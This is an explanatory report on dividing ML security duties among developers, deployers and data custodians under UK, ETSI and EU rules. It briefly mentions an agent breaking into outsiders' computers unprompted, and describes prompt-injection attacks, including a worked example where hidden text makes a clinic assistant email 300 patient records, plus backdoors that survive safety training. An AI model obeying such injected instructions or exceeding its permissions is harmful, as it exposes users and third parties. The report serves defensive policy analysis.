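# Who is responsible for securing machine learning: the duties of companies and governments

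## What securing machine learning means and who takes part

Machine learning (ML) is a way of building software that learns its behaviour from examples. Engineers choose the data and a training procedure, which adjusts a large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's answers fit the examples well enough. Banks use ML models to spot fraud, and email services use them to filter spam. Chatbots and coding assistants run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from text that developers collect from across the internet. ML security means protecting ML systems, their data and their surroundings from attack, and protecting other people when an ML system breaks into or misuses computers.

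Much of securing machine learning is ordinary computer security, because models run on servers that intruders can enter in the usual ways. But learning from data adds its own weaknesses, and it often involves more organisations. One company may train a model that hundreds of others build products on, so a flaw in the model can affect them all.

### Why a model is harder to repair than a program

In July 2001 the CodeRed worm attacked Microsoft's web server software through an error in a single line of code. A programmer can find and rewrite such a line, and the company can send the correction, called a patch, to everyone who runs the program. In early 2002 Microsoft halted new development for two months to fix its known security bugs. The routine that grew out of that episode later became standard across the industry, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues,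 2020).

A machine learning model has no single line of code that a developer can correct. If it mistakes one road sign for another, the mistake comes from many weights acting together, and usually the only way to fix it is to retrain the model. Retraining may make the model worse at something else or fail to remove the weakness. In 2016, users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. Siva Kumar and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that not every owner can do that, particularly once a model is running on devices far from the developer. They found no clear guidelines for patching a vulnerable model and no clear way to check that a patched model would work as well as before. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, still reflects this problem.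 It requires developers to provide security patches "where possible" and to have contingency plans for cases where no update is available.

Defences against attack also have a weaker theoretical basis in machine learning than elsewhere in computing. Cryptographers can prove that some of their methods are secure under stated conditions. No comparable proofs exist for the ML algorithms in wide use, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers adopt defences that appear to work, and then somebody breaks them. One pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and another team got round 13 published defences. The methods that have held up best have drawbacks. In adversarial training, for instance, developers attack their own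 model during training and teach it the correct answers, which takes more computing power and usually makes the model less accurate on normal inputs.

ML systems can still be defended. Developers can filter what goes into a model, deployers can limit what it can access, and the ordinary software around it can be patched. But some risk will usually remain, so somebody has to decide whether a system with a known weakness that can't be removed is fit for a given use. Much of the argument over responsibility is about who should make that decision.

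### The main attacks

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker wants, what the attacker controls and knows, and at what stage of the system's life the attack happens. An attacker may want to disable the system, make it give wrong answers, or extract confidential information from it. For models that generate text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth aim, which is to get around the owner's restrictions on how the system is used. Six kinds of attack matter most for the division of duties.

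**Evasion** means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Researchers have made a vision model misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Criminals tend to use cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a face recognition service that US state agencies used to verify identity, recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool it, some with masks and some with deepfakes or pictures of other people. A study of a commercial phishing-page detector similarly found that attackers cropped, masked or blurred images and did not need the mathematical methods common in the research literature.

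**Data poisoning** means corrupting training data so that the model learns what an attacker wants. Around the time of Tay, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to teach its spam filter to let their later messages through. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. Most documented cases involve systems that kept learning after release. Models trained on web pages can also be vulnerable, because dataset publishers often supply a list of web addresses instead of the files, and an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and change their content.

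In **model theft**, an attacker may send a model many carefully chosen questions and use the answers to work out its structure or build an imitation. Researchers have recovered one layer of commercial LLMs this way. Attackers may also break into a server and copy the weights, which gives them the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues leave such break-ins to traditional cybersecurity, but the owner loses at least as much. Theft is often a step towards further attacks, since an attacker who can inspect a model can design stronger attacks on it.

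**Extraction of private data** is possible because models memorise part of their training data. An LLM given the opening words of a passage about a real person will sometimes complete it with that person's email address or phone number. Even learning that someone's record was in the training data can reveal private information, such as a diagnosis if the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease.

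**Prompt injection** means hiding instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. It works because an LLM receives instructions and data through the same channel. For example, an email could contain an order to forward the user's private messages to the attacker, and an assistant that reads the inbox might carry it out. Researchers have also described a worm-like version, in which the assistant sends the malicious email on to everyone in the user's address book. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks indirect, to distinguish them from cases in which the user types the hostile instructions. A user who does that to get past a model's restrictions is attempting a jailbreak. The danger is greater with agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little human direction, because an attacker who hijacks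 an agent may be able to run programs through it.

**Compromised components** reach a system through its suppliers. Most organisations start from a large model that somebody else has trained, and an attacker can publish a model containing a backdoor. Researchers have shown that such backdoors can survive further training by the customer and training meant to make the model safe. The customer cannot inspect a model's weights for hidden faults the way an auditor inspects source code. A cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, lets the customer confirm that a file is the one the supplier released, but this does not help if the supplier's own copy was already compromised.

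Different organisations can stop each of these. Only the people who gather the training data can check it before the model learns from it, and the company that connects an assistant to an inbox decides whether the assistant may send mail.

### Protecting the system and protecting outsiders

All six attacks target the ML system or its users, and guarding against them is only part of ML security. An agent with a web browser and a command line can also get into a computer whose owner has never bought or used the agent. It might do so because an attacker hijacked it, because its user told it to, or without anyone asking. The 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, raised this problem.

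Protecting a model from attackers and preventing an agent from harming outsiders require different precautions, though people often treat them as one task. A developer could fully protect its model's weights from theft and still give an agent far too much freedom on the internet. The victims also differ, since an attacker who corrupts a model usually harms its owner and users, who chose to rely on it, while an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer harms someone who had no say and probably no warning.

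Most official guidance has focused on protecting the system. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, a 2024 consultation, covered cyber security risks to AI but not those "that stem from AI". NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview* has three areas, labelled Secure, Defend and Thwart. Thwart concerns a firm defending itself against attackers who use AI, for instance to write phishing messages. Harm that the firm's own agent might do to others is a separate matter.

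AI safety is broader than either task. A diagnostic model that misses tumours because a hospital's scanners differ from those that produced its training data is a safety failure, although it involves no attacker and no misuse of a computer. Siva Kumar and colleagues excluded such failures, counting only those that a malicious attacker causes. An agent that breaks into a computer unprompted has failed at both safety and security, so the boundary is less clear for agents. Safety and security also depend on each other. The UK government called cyber security "an essential precondition for the safety of AI systems". An attacker who can rewrite a model's instructions can undo the safe behaviour its developer trained into it.

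### Developers, deployers and the others

A developer creates or adapts a model or an ML system. A deployer uses one in its own operations or a customer's. These are the two central roles in the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) and in the ETSI standard that followed it, which both call the deployer a "system operator". The nearest term for a developer in the EU's AI Act is "provider". A data custodian controls permission to use the data behind a system and keeps that data intact. One model can have several custodians, because some of its data may come from the deployer and some from public databases.

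Users are the employees and consumers who work with the finished system. Its failures may also harm people who never use it. Regulators supervise this chain from outside, though a government department that buys a chatbot for its staff is a deployer like any other.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. A hospital that buys a model for reading scans is a deployer, and because it controls its patients' records, it is also a data custodian. If it then retrains the model on those records, it becomes a developer, because it has adapted the model, though perhaps no one there thinks of it that way. A company that trains its own agents and uses them on its own code combines the roles more completely, and has no outside customer to question it before the agents start work.

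Roles that overlap or change hands can leave no one responsible for some duties. Participants in NIST's 2025 working sessions described a tension between the push to adopt AI quickly and "unclear ownership for managing AI risk".

### Four sources of duty

A company's duty to take a security measure may come from a voluntary standard, a contract, a regulation or liability law. The simplest way to tell these apart is by what happens if the company ignores them.

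A company that ignores a voluntary standard faces no legal penalty for that alone. The UK code uses the word "shall" throughout, but its requirements apply only to those who choose to follow it. NIST's taxonomy carries a notice that it creates no legal requirement and no legal defence. Any pressure to comply is commercial. The UK government hoped that developers would use their commitment to security to stand out from competitors, and a large customer can refuse to buy from a supplier that follows no standard.

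If a company breaks a contract, the other party can claim damages or end the deal. A buyer can make a voluntary standard binding by requiring compliance in the contract. ETSI also recommends that developers and deployers agree in their contracts with users how they will help during and after an incident. But a contract generally protects only those who signed it, which usually excludes the owner of a computer that someone else's AI agent has broken into.

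When a company breaches a regulation, a public authority may be able to investigate, order changes and impose fines, often before anyone is harmed. Fines normally go to the state. Victims who want compensation have to rely on liability, the legal obligation to pay those harmed, and usually need to prove both the damage and its connection to what the company did or failed to do.

Software suppliers have often disclaimed liability in their terms of sale. The US National Cybersecurity Strategy called for a law against disclaiming liability for security vulnerabilities, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023) explains. The argument for such a law is that users of AI systems typically lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks themselves.

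One failure can trigger several of these at once. Suppose a compromised component leaks patient records from the hospital in the earlier example. The hospital may have a contract claim against its supplier, while a data protection authority investigates the hospital and the patients sue for compensation.

Few duties specific to ML existed in 2020, when 22 of the 25 organisations that gave Siva Kumar and colleagues a usable answer said they lacked the tools to secure their ML systems. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published joint guidelines for secure AI development. Agencies from 17 other countries endorsed them, and CISA (2023) counted 23 organisations behind them. NCSC's *UK develops new global guidelines for AI security* described them as the first of their kind to be agreed globally. Industrial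 Cyber's *CISA, NCSC roll out guidelines for secure AI system development* reported that suppliers of AI components were expected to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, but the guidelines were not binding. The UK government based its voluntary code of January 2025 on this work, and ETSI adopted the European standard that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. By early December 2026 binding laws covered some developers and deployers, and regulators had begun to investigate developers over security and safety incidents.

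## How standards divide the work between developers, deployers and data custodians

The UK's voluntary code of January 2025 and the European standard EN 304 223 contain the most detailed published account of who should do what to secure ML. Both divide the work into the same 13 principles and, for almost every one, list the roles with the main responsibility. Their wording is nearly identical because ETSI (2025) based the standard on the code.

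### From the 2023 guidelines to a European standard

The joint guidelines of November 2023, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) published, started from two roles. A "provider" gathers the data and then designs, deploys and maintains the system, while a "user" supplies inputs and receives outputs. The guidelines acknowledged that this arrangement was becoming uncommon, since providers often build on other companies' models, data and remote services. A company that sells a product built on another company's model is a provider to its customers and a user of that model. In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W (2023) wrote for the UK's NCSC that the main audience was these companies in the middle, which use models hosted by others.

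The guidelines placed most of the burden on providers at the top of the supply chain. Providers that could not remove a risk were expected to tell users further down the chain what risk they were accepting and how to use the component safely. The guidelines covered four phases, from design to operation, but addressed all their advice to "you", so they did not assign each task to a role.

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted from May to August 2024 on a draft code of 12 principles that divided responsibility between four roles: developers, system operators (deployers), data controllers and end-users. According to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 62% of the 109 people and organisations who answered the question about roles supported the split and 29% opposed it. The most common complaint among both supporters and opponents was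 that the list needed more roles.

In the final version, DSIT replaced "data controller", which already has a meaning in data protection law, with "data custodian". It extended "developer" to anyone who adapts a model, to reflect how people use open-source models. It also added a 13th principle on retiring a system, and a new group, "affected entities", for people and technologies that a system might affect even though they do not use it. Publishing cryptographic hashes of model components changed from a recommendation to a requirement, while being able to restore a system to a known good state changed from a requirement to a recommendation.

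Under the 2023 guidelines, providers should make the most secure settings the default and give customers high-quality audit logs at no extra charge. Neither recommendation has a counterpart in the code or the standard, though both would have helped customers who cannot see inside the product.

In April 2025 the code's content became a technical specification, TS 104 223. ETSI (2025) counted 72 separate items in it under the 13 principles. Hall explains in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* that a specification needs another round of consultation and voting by national standards bodies before it becomes a European standard. This specification's round ended on 8 December 2025. The standard differs little in substance from the UK code. It matches the roles to the terms of the EU's AI Act and counts whoever maintains a system as a system operator.

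DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the code's official web page, said the government would update the code to match the European text. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported in early 2026 that this would happen soon, but in May 2026 the page still showed no updates since January 2025. The delay matters little while the two texts are so similar. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a separate draft European standard on AI cybersecurity numbered prEN 18282, is more likely to cause confusion.

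### The 13 principles

The table lists the standard's principles and the roles the standard names as primarily responsible for each. The last two columns give the number of required and recommended provisions under each principle. A required provision contains the word "shall", and a recommended one contains "should" but not "shall".

| Phase | Principle | Primarily responsible | Required | Recommended |
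|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | Developers, deployers, data custodians | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as performance | Developers, deployers | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, deployers | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, deployers | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, deployers, data custodians | 6 | 1 |
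| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, deployers | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, deployers, data custodians | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, deployers | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and affected entities | None named | 4 | 1 |
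| Maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations | Developers, deployers | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Developers, deployers | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers, deployers | 2 | 0 |

The column of roles divides the work less than it seems to, because developers and deployers appear together in 11 of the 13 rows and only documentation belongs to one role alone. The entries for data custodians are also unreliable. The standard lists custodians under supply chain security, but none of the six provisions there mentions them. The only provision addressed to custodians alone is under principle 2, whose heading omits them. Readers therefore have to check the individual provisions to find each role's duties.

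**Design.** Before building a system, a developer or deployer has to document the problem it will solve, its security risks and the plan for reducing them. If the system will connect to other systems, it may have only the permissions it needs. The data custodian has to make sure that the planned use suits the sensitivity of the data. Developers and deployers then carry out threat modelling, which means working out how somebody might attack the system, including by poisoning its data. A developer that finds a threat it can't resolve has to tell the deployer, who then has to warn users. Developers also have to manage the risk from features the product doesn't need, such as image processing in a product that handles only text. The remaining design provisions cover staff training and human oversight.

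During development, developers, deployers and data custodians must all keep an inventory of their assets, including models and datasets, and protect sensitive data from unauthorised access. Developers must also keep training separate from other work. If they give customers access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests, they must add controls such as a limit on the number of requests, which makes copying the model slower. Developers and deployers must each publish a policy explaining how outsiders can report a vulnerability.

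Poisoned data is hard to spot, so a developer will probably discover it only after training, if at all. The standard therefore requires developers to record where their public training data came from and how they used it. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the time of collection. If someone later reports that attackers altered a website in a certain week, the developer can check whether it trained its model on the altered pages. Developers must also test models and systems before releasing them, and deployers must test systems before putting them to use, with the developer's support.

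**Deployment.** The deployer has to tell users what the system is for, how it may fail, and how it will use and store their data. An outside developer has to give the deployer the information needed for this.

During maintenance, developers pass security updates to deployers, who pass them on to users. Deployers must log what the system and its users do, and the standard recommends that they analyse the logs for signs of attack.

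An organisation that retires a model or hands it to someone else must involve the data custodian and securely delete anything that should not be kept. Otherwise, security problems can carry over from one system to the next.

### What "required" means in a voluntary document

DSIT expects organisations that choose to follow the code to meet at least every "shall" provision. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which DSIT commissioned, says that organisations are also expected to follow the recommendations unless the type of model makes them inapplicable. For example, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model may have reason to skip a recommendation written for companies that train their own.

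An organisation must therefore meet the code's requirements to claim honestly that it follows the code. That claim starts to matter when a customer relies on it, and Hall expects organisations to cite the European standard in procurement and supplier requirements. Governments have begun to use the standard too. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre based NCSC-IE's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) mainly on EN 304 223, though these guidelines are also only advisory. Being a European standard does not make EN 304 223 law, and the Estonian standards catalogue's entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) lists no directive or regulation behind it.

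Customers may find it hard to check a supplier's claim to meet the standard. Neither Sotiropoulos nor ETSI's own guide covers how to verify that an organisation meets each provision. A separate specification for this, TS 104 216, was still in development when techUK wrote about it in early 2026.

Some respondents to the UK consultation wanted the requirements to be mandatory immediately. DSIT declined, citing the 80% who supported its plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard. This support is weak evidence that a voluntary code will be enough, because most responses came from organisations, and many were from trade bodies whose members would have had to comply with a mandatory version.

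Of the standard's 72 provisions, 49 contain a requirement and 23 are purely recommendations. All six provisions on supply chains are requirements, but only one of the four on monitoring and one of the five on human responsibility are. A deployer has more freedom over how closely it monitors a running system than over how it prepares and documents one. DSIT announced that it had made continuous review of infrastructure a requirement, but the provision still says "should" in both the code and the standard.

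Many of the requirements also leave room for judgement, so two companies could meet the same requirement with very different levels of protection. Developers have to give confidential model weights "proportionate" protection. Deployers have to apply controls to the risks they find, but may take into account the cost and their own tolerance for risk. DSIT kept the code general to avoid being prescriptive. Only 45% of those who answered thought the draft had enough detail, and DSIT responded with the implementation guide.

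### Where the comparison with cloud computing fails

Cloud computing has an older way of dividing security between supplier and customer, called the shared-responsibility model. The cloud company secures its buildings, its machines and the software that keeps customers' systems separate, while the customer secures what it brings, such as its data, user accounts and settings. The division depends on the product. A customer who rents a bare virtual machine has to patch the operating system, but one who buys a finished email service doesn't.

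NCSC-IE adjusts its advice on machine learning to how much of a system an organisation has built and how much it has bought. In one of its scenarios, a department of about 500 people gives its staff an assistant that can access only what they type or upload. The department checks the vendor's security certificates, restricts what staff may submit and reviews the logs each month. In another, a department builds a public chatbot on an open-source model and hosts it itself. It then has to protect the model weights, keep the public part of the system separate from the internal part, and defend against people who try to extract internal documents through the chatbot. In both cases the deployer controls who has access and what the system can reach.

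The comparison with cloud security fails for the model itself. A cloud customer who has left a storage folder open to the public can find the setting and change it, but a deployer whose purchased model obeys hidden instructions can't find the fault in the weights, and usually can't retrain the model because the supplier keeps it. Responsibility for a resulting leak is also hard to divide. The developer's model followed the attacker's instruction, but the deployer connected the model to an inbox where the attacker could leave one, so each could reasonably blame the other.

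Testing reduces a deployer's risk but can't guarantee that a model is secure. NCSC-IE warns that AI systems are probabilistic and can produce unexpected results, so a model that didn't follow the instructions in a hundred hostile emails may still follow those in the next one. The supplier may also replace the model behind the same API, and the deployer's earlier tests may not apply to the new model. ETSI therefore recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and test it again, and that they let deployers preview the update or stay on a fixed version for a while.

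The standard requires a developer to warn deployers of threats it can't resolve and to support their testing. These duties are meant to make up for what deployers can't see themselves. However, the standard only recommends that developers share their own test results and the documentation of how they designed the system. DSIT explained that sharing documentation might be complex for some developers. That may be true, but it leaves a small deployer dependent on the supplier's goodwill for the information it most needs, while a large customer can demand that information in its contract.

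Permissions matter so much for a deployer because they let it decide what a bought model can read and do, even though it cannot make the model trustworthy.

### Hard cases

Fine-tuning a model means training it further on one's own examples. A deployer that does this becomes a developer too, like the hospital that retrains a bought model on its own records. ETSI's guide describes a mid-size software company that fine-tunes an openly available model and runs it as a fraud detection service. The company has to keep its training environment separate, document its data and test the fine-tuned model before release. These duties make sense because the added data could be poisoned, like any other training data.

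The term "developer" covers both the company that fine-tunes a model and the one that trained the original. The fine-tuner can't record where the original training data came from unless the first developer has published that information. The standard does not specify how to divide responsibility between them, but a reasonable reading is that each is responsible for its own stage of training, and that the fine-tuner treats the original model as an external component whose risks it must assess before use.

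The standard doesn't define "adapting" either. Retraining a model clearly counts. Rewriting the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, may also count, because it changes how the model behaves and the standard recommends that developers log such changes. The EU's AI Act has its own test for when a deployer takes on a provider's duties, so a company could be a developer under the standard but still a deployer under the Act.

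Anyone can download an openly released model, often without signing anything or giving a name. Its developer can still test it, document it, publish hashes and offer a corrected version, but can't notify unknown deployers or recall their copies. Under both the code and the standard, some of the developer's provisions are less applicable to open-source models. The platform that hosts the download may have no duties under the UK code, because the UK government considers organisations that offer models without developing or deploying them unlikely to be in scope. The government refers them to its codes on software and on cyber governance instead.

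A deployer that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model takes on more of the work. It has to justify the choice in writing, for instance by showing that no other supplier existed, and share that justification with its users. It also has to assess the risks and add controls. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's text of the 2023 guidelines advises treating an imported model as untrusted code, by scanning it and running it in isolation, because loading the file could let an attacker run programs on the machine. NCSC-IE adds that a deployer should keep checking whether anyone still maintains the model and have a replacement ready in case its developer withdraws it.

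A contract can partly restore the missing link between developer and deployer. In another of ETSI's scenarios, a small organisation openly releases a language model for legal work and earns money from support agreements. A law firm that pays for support can negotiate for warnings and fixes, while a firm that only downloads the model has to look for them itself, even though it may enter the same kind of confidential casework.

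A start-up with a staff of five may train a model, run it and control the data, so all the duties in the standard fall on the same few people. Some duties become trivial, such as the developer's duty to warn the deployer, because both are the same firm. The standard also recommends that developers verify that the data custodian's controls are in place, but this check is much weaker when one engineer does both jobs than when separate organisations or departments do them. Outside testers could provide an independent check, but the standard only recommends using them, and a small firm may not have the money.

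The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *A review of the UK government AI security guidance* warned that the controls could be difficult for smaller organisations, especially start-ups that make AI tools for clients. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about costs and other impacts in the UK consultation, 62% expected some, but very few gave figures. DSIT replied that a successful attack would cost more than good security, and offered its implementation guide to help small firms. Under the guide, a task that a high-risk system needs daily may be needed only once a year for a low-risk one. But a small firm that wants to claim it follows the standard must still address every requirement that applies to its roles.

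### A worked example: the clinic's assistant

Suppose a clinic pays an AI company for access to an LLM through an API. The clinic's technician uses it to build an assistant that helps with the shared inbox, and gives the assistant access to patient records and the ability to send mail. An attacker sends what looks like a referral letter. It contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find every patient with a certain diagnosis and email the list to an outside address. The assistant follows the instruction and emails out 300 records.

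The AI company is the developer of the model. The clinic is the deployer and the data custodian for its patients' records. It is also a developer because it created the assistant, although it never changed the model's weights. Its staff are end-users. The patients don't use the assistant, so they seem to belong among the "affected entities", but the standard defines that group as people who are "not directly affected by AI systems". The drafters presumably meant to include people like these patients, but the definition is badly worded.

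#### Before the attack

The AI company had to test its model as part of a security assessment before releasing it. It also had to warn the clinic about prompt injection, because this was a known threat that it could not fully resolve. The standard recommends that such a warning describe the possible harm and what the customer can do about it. A sentence in the terms of service saying that outputs may be unreliable would probably not meet this recommendation.

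The clinic had more to do. It had to investigate the AI company before buying, assess the model's risks, test the assistant before switching it on, and pass the warning about prompt injection on to its staff. As data custodian, it also had to ask whether medical records were suitable for this use at all.

The clinic's most important duty was to limit the assistant's permissions to what the job required. An assistant that drafts replies needs to read incoming messages and perhaps look up appointment times. It doesn't need to search every patient's diagnosis or send mail without staff approval. If the clinic had withheld either power, the hidden instruction would have done little damage. The 2023 guidelines similarly advised restricting the actions an AI component can trigger, if necessary with safeguards that don't themselves rely on AI.

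If the clinic relied on a receptionist to control the risk by checking outgoing mail, it had to back up that check with technical measures as well as a line in the staff handbook. For example, it could have used a system that holds each message until somebody approves it.

The standard requires developers and deployers to ensure that their systems are designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Read literally, this puts both the clinic and the AI company in breach whenever an attack succeeds. But the standard also states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls their owners apply. These statements are consistent only if "withstand" means taking reasonable precautions, and the standard does not specify which precautions are enough against prompt injection.

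#### During the attack

The clinic had to log what the assistant did, but analysing the logs for anomalies is only recommended. A clinic could therefore record the whole theft and still meet the monitoring requirement, even if nobody noticed for weeks. The AI company's limits on the number of API requests would probably not have helped, since the attack needed only a few ordinary-looking requests.

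Once somebody noticed, the clinic should have been able to turn to its incident plan. Both organisations had to have one and test it. The urgent step was to cut off the assistant's access to the mail system and the records. NCSC-IE suggests that deployers have a way to shut the system down and agree in advance with the developer how they will cooperate in an incident, with named contacts on each side. The standard does not include these details, but without a named contact a small clinic could spend the first hours looking for someone at the AI company to talk to.

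#### After the attack

The clinic had to have a recovery plan, and its logs should show which records the assistant sent and when. If the clinic changed the assistant's settings, as it surely would, it would have to redo its threat analysis before reconnecting the assistant. If the AI company could not fix the model with an update, it had to have other ways of reducing the risk, such as adding a filter for hidden text and telling its customers to restrict what their assistants can send.

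The standard does less for the patients. It only recommends helping them contain the damage, and they have no contract with the AI company that could make that help binding. None of the 72 provisions requires the clinic to tell the patients or a regulator about the leak, so any such duty has to come from other law, such as data protection law.

The standard also doesn't require the clinic to tell the AI company about the attack. Developers must pass warnings and updates to deployers, but deployers have no matching duty to report attacks to developers. The 2023 guidelines, by contrast, listed information sharing among the tasks of running a system. If the clinic fixes its own permissions without reporting the attack, the AI company may keep selling access to the same model to other clinics without knowing that the attack works.

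## Security duties the law puts on developers and deployers

Three EU laws require companies to secure ordinary ML products: the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A clinic in the EU must follow the GDPR, although the clinic in the worked example was free to ignore the European standard. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on data security, so its consumer regulator relies on a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In early December 2026, the GDPR and the American ban were fully in force, but most of the newer EU duties were about a year or more away.

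### What a high-risk system must resist

The AI Act's main security duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, and an annex to the Act lists these uses. They include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the legal news site National Law Review. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device.

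*Article 15* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must be resilient against outsiders' attempts to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, technical measures must prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

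Prompt injection isn't on the list, but the general duty almost certainly covers it, because a hidden instruction changes a system's outputs by exploiting a vulnerability. Systems that keep learning after release need extra safeguards to stop biased outputs from feeding back into later training, which is a narrower problem than the one that ruined Tay.

Providers are responsible for meeting Article 15. According to a recital, or explanatory note, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, they should take into account the underlying computer infrastructure as well as the model.

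How much security is "appropriate" remains open. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness but does not mention one for cybersecurity. Researchers keep breaking published defences, so a provider could choose a respected method in good faith and find a year later that it no longer works.

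### What deployers must do

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties but does not mention cybersecurity. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it runs. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. It must also keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

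A deployer's security duties under the EU AI Act depend heavily on the provider's instructions. If the instructions tell a bank not to connect a credit-scoring system to its public website, the bank breaks the law by connecting them. If the instructions don't discuss permissions, Article 26 does little to stop the bank from giving the system more permissions than it needs.

Article 26 is stricter than the European standard on two points. It makes monitoring compulsory, while the standard requires only logging. It also requires deployers to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, which the standard does not. A deployer that has reason to believe the system is dangerous even when used as instructed must stop using it and warn the provider and the authorities.

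### When a deployer becomes the provider

The AI Act's test for when a deployer takes on a developer's role is narrower than the European standard's. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards
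- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Retraining a high-risk scan reader on a hospital's own patient data might be a substantial modification, but not if the provider had already assessed that kind of retraining. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot to sound friendlier is a developer under the standard, but usually remains a deployer under the Act.

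Once the role passes to the deployer, the first provider no longer counts as the provider of that system. It must still supply technical documents, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the new provider access for testing. The standard only recommends this kind of sharing.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its models and other components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The requirement will be hard to apply to open-source general-purpose models, because a company that releases one can hardly sign an agreement with users it doesn't know.

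### The new dates and the older systems

None of these three articles applied yet in early December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Legislators explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Machinery is now handled separately, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

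Many systems will be exempt for longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Later units of the same type and model are treated as having entered the market with the first unit, so a recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without having to meet Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

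This exemption could discourage repairs, because the Digital Omnibus does not specify whether retraining a model to remove a weakness counts as a significant design change. If retraining counts, a developer that fixes an old model has to meet all the high-risk requirements, while a competitor that leaves the same weakness in place doesn't.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, whether or not they use ML. It places most of the duties on the manufacturer, the company that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Many ML developers will be manufacturers, but a deployer that only uses a product is not one.

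A manufacturer must assess its product's security risks and apply the results at every stage from planning to maintenance. The product must have secure default settings, control who can access it, and protect its data and commands from tampering. The manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for as long as the product is likely to be used, if that is shorter. It must also check third-party components carefully, including free ones. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell whoever makes or maintains the component and share any fix it has written. A company that discovers a backdoor in a downloaded model would therefore have to warn the model's developer.

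The hardest requirement for ML products to meet is that they enter the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is exploitable if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions, as with prompt injection in an assistant that reads email. Read literally, the rule would keep many LLM products off the market, because nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection completely.

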